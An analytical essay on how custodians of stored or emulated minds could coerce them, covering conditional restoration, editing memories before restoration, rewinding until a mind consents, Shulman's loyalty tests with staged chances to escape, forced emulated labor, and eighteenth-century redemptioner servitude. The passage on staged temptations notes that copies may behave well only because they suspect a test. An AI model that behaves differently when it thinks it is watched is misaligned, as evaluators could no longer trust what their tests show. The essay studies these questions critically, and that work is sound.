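# Coercion by custodians of stored minds: conditions on restoration and editing before it

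## Stored minds, their custodians and what counts as coercion

A stored mind is a record of a mind, human or artificial, that is complete enough to run again but is not running now. The usual example is an emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. The custodian is whoever physically controls the record and the means to run it or withhold it. That could be a company, a hospital, a government, a relative or a thief.

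Custodians have power over stored minds because a mind that is not running cannot hire a lawyer, look for a better keeper or notice tampering. A custodian who holds the only copy decides whether that mind ever thinks again, and can ask for loyalty, labor or money in return. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that someone could imprison, copy, manipulate or murder digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside seeing it, and compares pirating such a mind to kidnapping.

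Nobody has yet stored a human mind in runnable form, though the science behind it has advanced a good deal in the past two years. The weights of an AI model (the numbers set during training) can sit on a disk for years and then run again, but people disagree about whether any current model has a mind.

### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any method, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. The paper's minimum for an emulation is roughly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, the variety of cell types, and a model that runs on the timescale of neuron firing. As of 2025, nobody had recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The largest piece of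 human brain tissue mapped down to the synapse was about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the brain.

Most of the recent progress is in flies. In September 2026 a consortium published the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It has 166,700 neurons, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the reconstruction at the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. A month later Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues turned a similar map from a female fly into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons and ran it, untrained, in a simulated body (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). The body reached 95% of the odor sources in a set of walled arenas. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which but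 kept the same number of connections.

Wiring therefore accounts for much of the model's behavior, but not all of it. Some known pathways failed in the model because the map leaves out electrical synapses and the brain's ongoing activity. The researchers also connected the network to the body with hand-written rules. The wiring determined whether the body approached or avoided an odor, but one of those rules computed the turn.

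None of this preserves a particular fly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that neuroscientists objected because a simplified brain model only chose among a few behaviors, which were carried out by a body model that could already walk and groom. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes, among other criteria, that an upload should carry an individual's specific memories or synaptic weights. This criterion matters most for custody, since nobody would pay to get back a generic fly or a generic human. Stanford's "digital twin" of the human brain would be generic, because the team will train it on some 14,000 hours of imaging from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

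*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

Storage requirements affect who could become a sole custodian. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images needed to map a human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, while running a human-scale model would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, several hundred thousand times less. Few organizations could afford a second set of the raw images, but a finished emulation would be much cheaper to copy, so a custodian who held the only copy of one would probably do so by choice.

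Some people are already handing over their brains for preservation, or plan to. Preservation firms and cryonics organizations fix brain tissue chemically, or cool it into a glass below −130 °C. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes the hope that later technology will read the structure and start the mind again. The company Nectome claims in *Less Dead* that its method preserves every synapse. A preserved brain is not yet a stored mind, because nobody can run it, but its keeper would become a custodian once somebody could. One reader of Song's *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive* worried about a copyable version of their consciousness being held by strangers who might not like them.

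### Whether restoration counts as survival

A custodian's leverage over the mind itself depends on the person who wakes up being the same person who went into storage. If restoration only produces a lookalike, the original has little selfish reason to meet the custodian's conditions.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He is fairly confident that it would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with computational parts that do exactly the same job, so that behavior never changes. Consciousness would either vanish at a single replacement, fade while the patient sincerely reported no change, or stay. Chalmers finds the first two hard to believe and concludes that it stays. On identity, he only leans toward survival, calls himself "genuinely unsure", and would hesitate before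 having his own brain destroyed for a scan. Bostrom and Shulman say more firmly that emulation can be survival for the person emulated, like regaining consciousness after a coma, though they offer all their propositions tentatively.

The dissent is serious, and Chalmers himself sets it out. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, Dave walks out of the clinic while a digital Dave starts up in the computer. The one with the body seems to be Dave, and the digital one seems to be a copy. But if the digital Dave is a copy when the body lives, why would destroying the body turn him into the original? One reply is that a person continues as whichever successor is closest, so the answer depends on whether the body is still around. Many people find it odd that a person's survival should depend on what happens to somebody else. Philosophers who hold that a person is a living organism, as Eric Olson does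 in *The Human Animal* (1997), avoid the puzzle by denying that any software could be Dave.

This dissent leaves the custodian with more leverage than one might expect, because people respond to demands according to what they believe. Anyone who arranged for storage presumably believed they could survive that way, and their family may believe it too. The objection is also strongest when a mind moves from brain to machine. A mind that already ran as software, and that its custodian only paused, doesn't lose an organism when it is stopped and restarted.

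Survival may also come in degrees. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person, Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup. She loses those five months, including a knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, she would lose far more, and being restored from a backup made at age five would be close to death. Custodians can therefore hold better and worse versions of the same person, which affects what they can demand for restoring one.

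### Two levers

Conditional restoration is the more familiar way to use the power. The custodian sets a condition for restoring the mind and lets the mind, or the people who care about it, decide whether to accept. The custodian tries to influence what they will accept without changing what they want.

Pre-restoration editing means changing the mind's memories, beliefs or dispositions before running it, and so it changes who does the agreeing. A custodian could remove the memory of a promise to restore the mind for free, or add gratitude, or make a lifetime of service seem attractive. The mind would then accept sincerely, and an observer who saw only the conversation would find nothing wrong with it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they add that consent is not a reliable safeguard where somebody has engineered it. (Experiments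 on mice and language models show that some editing of this sort is already possible.)

Heavy editing also reduces how much of the original mind the custodian is offering to restore. Schwitzgebel asks how far a backup's personality and values can diverge before the restored being merely resembles the original, and answers that this too is a matter of degree. A custodian who rewrites enough of a mind has arguably created someone else and left the original in storage.

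### Bargaining with a mind that is switched off

A stored mind cannot negotiate, so the bargaining has to happen in one of three ways.

A person can sign a contract before storage, while still able to compare custodians and walk away. That bargaining power disappears once storage begins, because the custodian can then demand more than the contract allows and the stored person cannot complain. The restored person also won't remember a contract signed after the last save. In Schwitzgebel's story, Shriya agrees in July to give lectures in China, but she is restored from a March backup and dreads a commitment she does not remember making.

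A relative, a trustee or an organization set up for the purpose can bargain in the stored mind's place. This representative can sue, look for better terms elsewhere and go to the newspapers. But the custodian can exploit the representative's grief, and the representative may promise labor that someone else will have to perform.

The custodian can also run the mind briefly and make the proposal to it directly. If the mind refuses, the custodian restores its saved state and tries again, and the mind hears each proposal as if it were the first. If the mind would accept any demand up to some number of years of labor between 2 and 100, the custodian can find that number to within a year in seven runs by starting in the middle and halving the range after each answer. Bluffing doesn't help the mind, because the custodian can keep trying until it finds the pressure that makes the mind give in. A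 mind that would never accept more than ten years is in a stronger position, because repeated runs would confirm that limit. The custodian would then have to settle for ten years, edit the mind, or keep only the copies that gave in.

### Threats and offers

Whether any of this is coercion depends on how it compares with a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise have been in. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) uses this baseline to distinguish threats from offers. A threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline if they refused, while an offer would leave them better off if they accepted.

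Whether "I will restore you if you serve me" is an offer or a threat depends on what the speaker already owes the stored mind. Suppose a salvage dealer finds the mind's record on an abandoned disk, never promised anyone anything, and would have to spend heavily to run it. If the dealer owes the mind nothing, the baseline is that the mind stays off, so the proposal is an offer. If the speaker is instead a storage firm that took a fee and promised to restore the mind as soon as it could, the baseline is restoration with no service attached, so the same sentence is a threat to withhold what the firm owes.

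Nozick noticed that "otherwise" can mean what would probably happen or what morally ought to happen. In one of the essay's examples, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating in exchange for a favor. Compared with what would probably happen, this is an offer. But Nozick thought that when the two meanings differ, a proposal should generally be compared with whichever course of events its recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. By the same reasoning, the storage firm cannot turn its demand into an offer by breaking its promises so regularly that nobody expects restoration any more.

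In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer set the baseline for judging a proposal by what one party owes the other. He argued that coercion excuses someone from a bargain only if the proposal was wrongful and the victim had no reasonable alternative to accepting it. A patient who must lose a leg or die has no reasonable alternative to surgery, but the surgeon does not coerce the patient, because proposing the surgery is not wrongful. A stored mind nearly always lacks a reasonable alternative, so whether its custodian coerces it depends almost entirely on what the custodian owes it, and people will disagree about that. A promise creates a duty, and so, presumably, does having switched the mind off without its consent. It is much less clear whether a stranger who could restore a mind at moderate cost has a duty to rescue it.

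Even the stranger may have a lesser duty to let others restore the mind. David Zimmerman, in "Coercive Wage Offers" (1981), argued that an offer can be coercive when the person making it actively keeps the other from a better situation, as when a factory owner kidnaps a worker to an island and then offers him a poorly paid job there. The salvage dealer who declines to pay for restoration is only declining to help. But if a charity is willing to pay and the dealer refuses to let it copy the disk, the dealer is acting much more like the kidnapper.

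Two complications arise only for minds that can be stopped and edited. The first is that the mind is awake during a trial run, so "agree or I switch you off" sounds like a threat to kill it, even though its baseline a minute earlier was storage. A custodian who owed the mind nothing before the run may owe it something after waking it. Editing raises a deeper problem, because an edited mind may prefer service to freedom and so judge itself better off than any baseline. The comparison with the baseline only makes sense if it uses the preferences the mind had when it went into storage.

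### What restoration would cost

Suppose restoring a mind takes the custodian the equivalent of 2 years' labor and gives the mind 100 years of life. In return, the custodian wants years of service. Assume for simplicity that the mind places no value on the years it serves. If it serves *p* years, the custodian gains *p* − 2 years and the mind gains 100 − *p*. Any term between 2 and 100 years leaves both better off than no deal, and the total gain to be divided is 98 years.

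A sole custodian who can make one final demand might ask for 99 years, and the mind would still do better by accepting, since its only alternative is to stay off. An even split of the gain would put the demand at 51 years. If a rival holds an equally good copy, the rival can offer to restore the mind for 50 years, the first custodian can offer 49, and each has reason to keep undercutting the other until the demand is close to 2. The mind then keeps nearly 98 years. The rival's copy improves the mind's outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses, while the cost of restoration stays the same.

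Competition between custodians keeps their demands low only if their copies are equally good. Suppose the rival's backup is so old that the mind would value restoration from it at only 70 years. If the rival's best offer is to demand 2 years in return, the mind gains 68, and the holder of the better copy can demand up to 32. Rivals must also not agree on terms with each other, and somebody must be awake to compare their offers. Competition doesn't protect a mind after editing, because a mind that now wants to serve will not look for a custodian who demands less.

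If the salvage dealer, who owes nothing, asks for 51 years, this is an offer by the baseline test, and both sides gain. Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that such a bargain can still be exploitative because one side takes unfair advantage of the other's position. He suggested comparing the terms with the price a competitive market would have produced. Here that is about 2 years, so the dealer gets about 49 more years solely because he has the only disk.

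Wertheimer took seriously the difficulty that the dealer may be free to do nothing. If leaving the mind in storage is permissible, it is odd to condemn a bargain that both parties prefer to that. One reply, which seems right, is that being free to refuse a transaction does not make every way of entering it fair. But outlawing the 51-year price would still create a practical problem, because a dealer whom the law holds to exactly 2 years has no reason to restore the mind, so the mind stays in storage.

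## Saved copies of emulated workers

The salvage dealer wanted 51 years of work from one mind. A custodian who can copy the mind may never need to bargain for such a long term. The custodian can get the same amount of work by running a hundred copies for about six months each, or by starting the same saved state once a day for about 18,600 days, and can also choose which moment of the person's life to start from.

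Most of the theory on this comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author. They mainly asked what a competitive economy would do with workers whom anyone could copy, and treated how somebody might force such workers to serve as a side question. But a coercive custodian could use nearly all of the techniques they describe.

### Cheap copies and pliable people

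Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" (Extropy, 1994) supposes that engineers learn to copy a brain before they can write software as capable as one. Its main example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't much care whether more of her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which will start from scratch while the original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings. She agrees if the copy's wages would make its life worth living, perhaps even if the copy starts out owing the price of its own brain and body. Unless somebody stops her, she keeps making copies until wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest she will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of one person who was willing to work for little.

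Hanson expected investors to speed this up by lending to capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay.

In the bargaining described earlier, competition between custodians led them to demand less in return for restoration. Copying weakens the minds' position because it makes them compete with each other. A custodian with a thousand stored lawyers needs to run only the one who asks for least, in as many copies as there is work for, and the other 999 can no longer offer their labor in exchange for being run. Refusing to serve more than ten years is a strong position only for a mind without substitutes, since a custodian can leave any other mind in storage and run one that accepts its terms.

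Hanson wrote in the 1994 article that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves under torture that would leave no physical evidence. He thought that torture or the software equivalent of drugs, combined with rerunning experiments from identical starting points, could change an upload's values quickly. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary people vary enough to make it unnecessary, but he expected someone to try it if it worked. He added in a footnote that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if experimenters found it easier to get legal permission to work on their brains. Those patients would already be held by a custodian and unable to object.

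### Shulman's procedure

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an organization could use saved states to get both high output and dependable loyalty. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The organization first saves a worker's state regularly and finds the moment when the worker performs best. People do much less when they are tired, bored or distracted, and nothing when asleep. For each short task, the organization starts a copy from the peak moment, lets it finish, deletes it and gives the hardware to the next fresh copy. For a longer job, one copy first learns the background, and later copies start from its saved state. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. Hanson (2016), in *The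 Age of Em*, calls copies that last no longer than a workday "spurs" and estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the employer gives up the chance for them to learn from their work.

Copies started from the same saved state begin with the same motives, so whatever the organization learns about the loyalty of a few holds for the rest at the moment they start. Shulman proposed exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. A staged situation might give a copy an apparently safe chance to sell a secret or escape. Hanson expects emulations to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, and thinks this will make them especially loyal in unusual situations, because any odd opportunity might be a test. This suspicion helps an employer but makes the tests less informative, since a copy may behave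 well only because it thinks it is being tested.

Copies of the chosen state are then put to work. Experience changes people's values, so copies who do different jobs would gradually come to disagree with one another and with their employer. The organization therefore deletes each copy after a short time and replaces it with a fresh one from the original save. Shulman imagined staffing a whole army, bureaucracy and police force this way, with perhaps one such copy for every other resident.

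This loyalty procedure selects minds without altering them. Shulman also discusses altering the software, mainly to raise productivity, but expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Suppose a custodian holds 10,000 stored minds, 10 of which would serve it faithfully from their own inclinations. It puts a copy of each through five staged temptations. A faithful mind always resists, and any other mind has a one in ten chance of resisting each temptation. All 10 faithful minds pass, and the chance that at least one of the other 9,990 also passes is about one in ten. The custodian can then copy any of the 10 a million times. That estimate is too optimistic, because a mind clever enough to recognize one test will probably recognize the other four. Inspecting the software would help with this problem if anyone knew how to identify loyalty that way.

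A custodian can select even among saved states of a single person. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to save archive copies at least every five minutes of their own time, or about 105,000 a year. Some will date from moments when the person was grateful, frightened, newly in debt or about to learn something discreditable about the custodian. By choosing which state to restore, the custodian gets much of what it might want from pre-restoration editing without changing any memories in that state.

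Shulman's workers accept deletion willingly, either because they care more about the shared aims or because they regard the next copy as themselves. The 1994 article compares this attitude to that of someone who got too drunk to remember a party. The belief that a person survives as a copy is common. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman adds that emulations concerned for themselves would prefer to escape. But a copy that expects to go home at the end of the day has no reason to try, so a custodian without willing workers could prevent escapes by lying about the schedule.

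Some philosophers object to the testing itself. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then makes her safe through confinement, surveillance and changes to her goals. They argue that such a process is apt to wrong any mind that merits moral consideration, through suffering, systematic deception and wrongful destruction. They would delay building minds like Emma until the ethical problems are resolved, rather than build them without safeguards. Their objection applies to Shulman's tests even if the workers who emerge are content, because the tests could also wrong the copies who faced the temptations, including those who failed.

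### Where Hanson disagrees

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to agree on values, but doubts that this would let them coordinate on a scale much larger than a firm. Evolution and human institutions have produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Shulman seems to treat a mind's values as something like a small file that every copy can easily carry. Hanson thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind, so detecting and removing differences could take a lot of work. Human minds are also already well adapted to loyal teams, and adapting them further might reduce their mental agility.

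His most practical objection concerns learning. If an organization allows only brief copies of one central worker, no copy fully adapts to a particular task. If it lets copies adapt, it may be unable to merge what they have learned into one mind. Shulman's fresh saves after training partly answer this, but each save also preserves whatever the worker has concluded about the employer. A custodian who wants the skill without the resentment would have to edit the save, so selection does not replace editing.

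Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. Emulations would need such rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them. A copy can also agree to its terms before it exists, through its original, who accepts that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

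The person who agrees to the terms before being copied is not in the same position as the copy who has to comply with them. The copy remembers agreeing at a time when it thought it was about as likely to wake up as the original as it was to wake up as the copy. Afterwards it owes the debt, without the spouse and job that the original still has. If a custodian runs the hardware, sets its price and carries out evictions, the copy's prior agreement protects the custodian more than the copy.

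### Whether forced labor would pay

Neither side of this debate thinks that the ability to copy workers would by itself abolish slavery. The economist Bryan Caplan asked why owners would not threaten emulations with hunger and pain, as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union did with forced laborers. In a reply quoted in Caplan (2016), Hanson said he had carefully avoided claiming that emulations would not be slaves.

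A month later Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves. He expected that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not either, and that humans would at first control whose brains were copied and where the copies woke up. Caplan thinks that, apart from law and morality, owners' only selfish reason not to use slaves is that they don't know how much a worker can really do. With copying, an owner could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives and recording what they achieve, then threaten every later copy with terrible pain if it falls short. Owners would also choose docile people to copy. Caplan calls this a great outcome, but only because he believes emulations would not be conscious.

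Caplan was replying to Hanson's post *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, which draws on the history of slavery. Owners used full control, enforced by pain, for jobs such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. Where work needed judgment or goodwill, they more often let slaves manage the details and keep part of what they earned, or converted their claim on the slave into a debt. Slaves made up only about a tenth of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. Hanson expects most jobs for emulated workers to be complex, and debt to work about as well as ownership. But he concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive captive could fill a whole slave sector.

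A human owner would find supervision harder than Caplan allows. In *The Age of Em*, typical emulations think a thousand times faster than people, so an owner who checked once a day would leave the workers alone for nearly three years of their own time. Peter McCluskey, one of Caplan's readers, raised this difficulty under the post. But the owner could appoint loyal copies as overseers and run them at the workers' speed.

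Hanson's other reassurance is that emulations would earn so little that owning them would hardly be profitable. Whether this holds depends on how low wages fall. *The Age of Em* puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If free workers cost only 3% more than their hardware, an owner who pays no wages saves almost nothing, and the cost of guarding the workers would use up that saving. If they cost four times as much as their hardware, the owner saves three quarters of the wage bill and can afford plenty of guards.

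The reassurance is weakest when a custodian holds a rare mind. Low wages come from competition between interchangeable workers, and no other worker can undercut the only living expert on a failing reactor or replace someone's daughter.

All of this also assumes that emulations arrive while human labor is still valuable. Bradley and Saad describe deep learning as advancing much faster than emulation. If other software does the work more cheaply, a custodian has little reason to demand labor from a stored human and more reason to demand money from that person's family.

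### Asking until the answer is yes

A custodian with one unwilling mind and no substitute for it can still rewind the mind after each refusal and ask again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one yes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the mind has a 1% chance of agreeing at each attempt, the custodian has an even chance of success after 69 attempts and about a 95% chance after 300. If each conversation takes ten minutes of the mind's time, 300 of them take 50 hours, or three minutes of real time at a thousand times human speed. On average, the mind will refuse 99 times before it agrees. Because each attempt starts from the same saved copy, the copy that agrees will believe the custodian asked only once.

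Independence is a strong assumption here because it requires every attempt to have the same 1% chance, whatever happened in the others. Erasing the mind's memory helps, since the mind cannot become more stubborn with practice, but something must still vary from one run to the next. If the software is deterministic and the custodian repeats exactly the same words at the same point, the mind gives the same answer every time, so 300 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

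Minds can also differ in how likely they are to accept, even if the average chance is 1% per attempt. If one mind in a hundred would always accept and the other 99 never would, 300 attempts on a randomly chosen mind succeed only 1% of the time. If half of all minds have a 2% chance of accepting on each attempt and the other half would never accept, 300 attempts succeed about 50% of the time. Firm principles therefore protect a mind against repeated attempts in a way that reluctance does not.

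The formula can also understate the danger, because the custodian remembers what the mind forgets. It can drop the arguments that failed, lengthen the conversations that nearly worked and learn which relative's name makes the mind hesitate. Bostrom and Shulman note that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses and perfect attacks that would then work on every copy of the same person. A copy with an honest custodian is thus at risk from whatever a dishonest custodian learned from its twin. (Cryptographic limits on rewinding might help, if the mind's owner arranged them in time.)

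### What the consent is worth

People ordinarily treat a competent adult's agreement as evidence that the terms are tolerable, because most people refuse terrible ones. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the custodian can keep asking until the mind says yes. Suppose the mind would accept fair terms 90% of the time and unfair terms 1% of the time. If the custodian asks once, a yes is 90 times as likely under fair terms as under unfair ones. If the custodian can ask up to 300 times and report only the yes, a yes is almost certain under fair terms and about 95% likely under unfair ones, so it hardly distinguishes them. An outsider would also need to see the refusals, but the custodian controls the records.

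Controlling what the copy knows has a similar effect. "Lena" (2021), a short story by Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, is written as an encyclopedia entry on the first brain scan that could be run. Operators get the most cooperation by telling each new copy that the date is 2033, early enough that it still thinks of itself as a research pioneer. Later dates make it ask awkward questions. Although the story is fiction, the method requires no editing or threats, only a state saved before the person had reason to be suspicious. The copy agrees to work because of outdated beliefs about the world.

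Selection is harder to judge, since nobody needs to deceive the worker. A worker who loves contract law and wants little else may be better off running than stored. Bostrom and Shulman accept that giving an AI specific motivations is not generally wrong. But they worry that if the market rewarded compliance, an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also advise against making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would endorse having been made. On their view, a custodian is responsible for how the worker's life goes, even if the worker agreed to the arrangement. That seems right, because when a custodian picks a worker from 10,000 candidates for agreeableness, the worker's agreement is mostly evidence of how the custodian chose.

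Bostrom and Shulman's propositions also treat software piracy as potentially equivalent to human trafficking as well as kidnapping, which fits what Hanson feared in 1994. Someone who steals an emulation takes a worker, not just a product, and can make more copies of that worker. Bostrom and Shulman expect that governments might coerce people into changes that instill loyalty to the authorities, and that criminals might alter victims to exploit them. Some of these changes would make the person want to keep them, and so resist having them reversed. The safeguards they suggest include stricter standards for informed consent and letting an earlier saved state of the person review a change and veto it. That review would protect the person only if someone other than the custodian chose the earlier state.

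### Workers without legal personhood

A worker who could sue would have some protection even against a custodian who had obtained consent by these methods. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), a commentary on the Amazon comedy series *Upload*, the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin consider someone who could not sue. In the series, a company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a digital afterlife. According to the abstract of Marinotti and Lubin's longer article, *The Law Of The Upload* (2024), the company can edit, reset or delete customers depending on the plan they pay for. The main character, Nathan, accepts the terms of service on a hospital gurney. His girlfriend holds the account and controls what he buys, wears and eats.

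Nathan cannot work for pay, own property or make contracts. Horizen owns whatever the uploads create, and Marinotti and Lubin find support for this in existing law. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human authors. A court in Shenzhen recognized copyright in stories written by a program called Dreamwriter, but it gave the rights to Tencent, the company that built the program. If courts treated uploads like Dreamwriter, Horizen could make them work indefinitely by threatening to delete them, and the uploads would have no one to turn to for help.

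Contract law might not protect uploads either. Under California law, as Marinotti and Lubin describe it, unequal bargaining power alone does not void a standard-form contract; the terms must also be overly harsh or one-sided. An upload's terms plainly are, but a court that did not regard the upload as a person would not count the harshness as a harm to anyone. For the same reason, the upload could not sue if Horizen broke its own terms. The baseline test depends on what the custodian owes the mind. If the law does not treat the upload as a person, the custodian owes it nothing, and even a demand for endless work would count as an offer.

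This is a reading of a television comedy whose law is partly the scriptwriters' invention. A real court might well hesitate to put someone's emulated husband in the same legal category as a story-writing program. But Nathan signed away his legal standing while he was alive and had full legal rights, because he would otherwise have died within minutes. Activists in the series campaign for everyone to have the right to be uploaded, including people who cannot afford it, but they don't challenge the terms of service.

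## Atlantic passage paid for in labor

In the eighteenth century, Europeans who could not afford the voyage to America could pay for it with years of work. Before boarding, British emigrants usually signed an indenture, a contract that fixed how long they would serve. A captain or merchant then sold the indenture to an employer in the colonies. German-speaking emigrants more often sailed on credit. People called them redemptioners because on arrival they had a short time to find someone to redeem the debt. If no friend or relative paid, they stayed on the ship until an employer paid the captain in return for a term of service.

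The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Indentured Servitude* reports that indentures suited the young single men who made up much of the Irish migration, while families from the Rhine lands used redemption. About 55,000 German speakers came through Philadelphia between 1737 and 1754, according to Zonderman's *Sailing Souls* (2019). Up to half of the passengers in the third quarter of the eighteenth century traveled on credit, and the merchant added 20% to the cost of their travel.

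Farley Grubb, an economist at the University of Delaware, notes in *Redemptioner Immigration to Pennsylvania* (1986) that the kind of contract made no practical or legal difference once an employer had bought a servant. The contracts differed in what was settled before the ship sailed. An indentured servant knew the number of years but not the master, while a redemptioner knew the fare and had to bargain after landing over how many years to serve, usually with no money and no way home.

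Someone who signs with a storage firm while healthy is in roughly the position of an indentured servant. If the custodian sets its terms only after storage, the stored person is worse off than a redemptioner, who agreed on the fare in advance and was awake to negotiate the rest.

### Mittelberger's account

*Gottlieb Mittelberger's Journey to Pennsylvania, 1754* is one of the two most cited eyewitness accounts of the Philadelphia sales. Mittelberger, an organist who sailed with about 400 other passengers in 1750, describes people losing their independence well before they saw the ocean. The Rhine boats stopped at 36 customs houses, the ships waited for weeks in Holland, and food there was so expensive that poor travelers spent nearly everything they had. Some people who could have paid the fare when they left home must have had to borrow it by the time they boarded.

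The crossing cost £10, or 60 florins, for anyone over ten. Children from five to ten travelled at half price, and younger children travelled free. At Philadelphia, only passengers who could pay or give security went ashore. Employers came aboard, picked out healthy people and bargained with them. Adults agreed to serve three to six years, and children between 10 and 15 had to serve until they were 21. The sick waited on board for two or three weeks within sight of the city, and Mittelberger thought that many who died there would have recovered on land.

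Different buyers often took the husband, the wife and the children. Parents could go free by passing their debt to an older child, whom they might then not see for years. If a husband or wife died after the halfway point of the voyage, the survivor owed both fares. Children who lost both parents after that point owed the whole family's fares.

Mittelberger also reports that a servant who wanted to leave early to marry had to pay £5 or £6 for each remaining year. A £10 fare had bought the master three to six years of labor, at roughly £1.70 to £3.30 a year, so buying back a year cost at least one and a half times its original price. Some servants had owed more than the fare, and one who had learned English and the work was worth more than a new arrival. Still, the servant could buy the years back from only one master, although there had been several possible buyers when the servant sold them.

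Mittelberger probably made the trade look worse than it was. He had promised emigrants who regretted leaving that he would warn people at home, and he hoped his readers would stay in Germany. He was angry with the "newlanders", recruiters who he believed had meant to cheat his own family, and he admits that part of his account is hearsay. He himself did well in Pennsylvania, and he even praises its liberty, including the freedom to practice any trade without a guild's permission.

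Grubb, working later from the records, corrects him on several points. Fewer than 3.5% of German passengers were sick when they landed. Serving until 21 was a rule of thumb for children, and many contracts departed from it. Grubb also found no contracts in which children served for their parents, though husbands and wives did sign jointly. But those contracts date from 1771 onward, after Pennsylvania had tightened its rules, so they cannot settle what happened in 1750.

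Some voyages were also far deadlier than the average. Grubb found that the standard deviation of death rates across voyages was as large as the mean. Henry Keppele, later a leading Philadelphia merchant, arrived in 1738 on a ship where about 60 of 312 passengers survived. In 1817 the *Hope* left Amsterdam with 346 passengers, of whom 94 died at sea or in quarantine. Barnes (2019), in *Soul-Sellers, Herring-Boxes, and Desperate Emigrants*, recounts that a passing English ship offered food and medicine when the passengers were already too weak to stand, and the captain refused.

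Barnes points out that experienced traders had a reason to keep passengers healthy, since strong laborers sold for more. The halfway rule weakened that incentive, because a captain could still collect the fare of someone who died late in the voyage.

### Competition among buyers

Mittelberger describes a sale in which the captain held all the power. In *The Auction of Redemptioner Servants, Philadelphia, 1771–1804* (1988), Grubb used 4,455 contracts made by German and British servants to test whether redemptioners got bad terms because they could not look freely for a master. He matched names in the sale records to passenger lists and customs records to find details such as the servants' ages, families, ports of departure and literacy. He then estimated how such characteristics affected the terms, separately for each nationality and for the years before and after the Revolution.

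On average, servants' compensation equaled that of free laborers in the area. More productive workers got shorter contracts. Redemptioners from Ulster served 23% less time than those from Dublin, and Germans who sailed from London served 12% less than those who sailed from Rotterdam. Grubb concluded that competition among buyers had overcome the limits on searching.

The comparison depends on rough estimates. Nobody knows how many days a year a free laborer worked, so Grubb assumed about five days out of six. He also had two estimates of artisans' incomes that he could not reconcile. Even if pay was equal, conditions were not, since masters had the right to inflict moderate corporal punishment on servants. Sales records also leave out anyone who died before finding a buyer. The main result still seems credible, because contract lengths would not have followed productivity so closely if buyers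 could have dictated terms.

Competition helped redemptioners in particular because they bargained over how many years they would work. Suppose a passenger owes £10 and a year of their work is worth £2.50 to an employer, after food and lodging. A lone employer might insist on eight years. If several employers want the passenger, one will offer seven, another six, and so on until the term approaches four years, when the work just covers the debt. The captain receives £10 in every case, so the passenger gets the whole benefit of the bidding.

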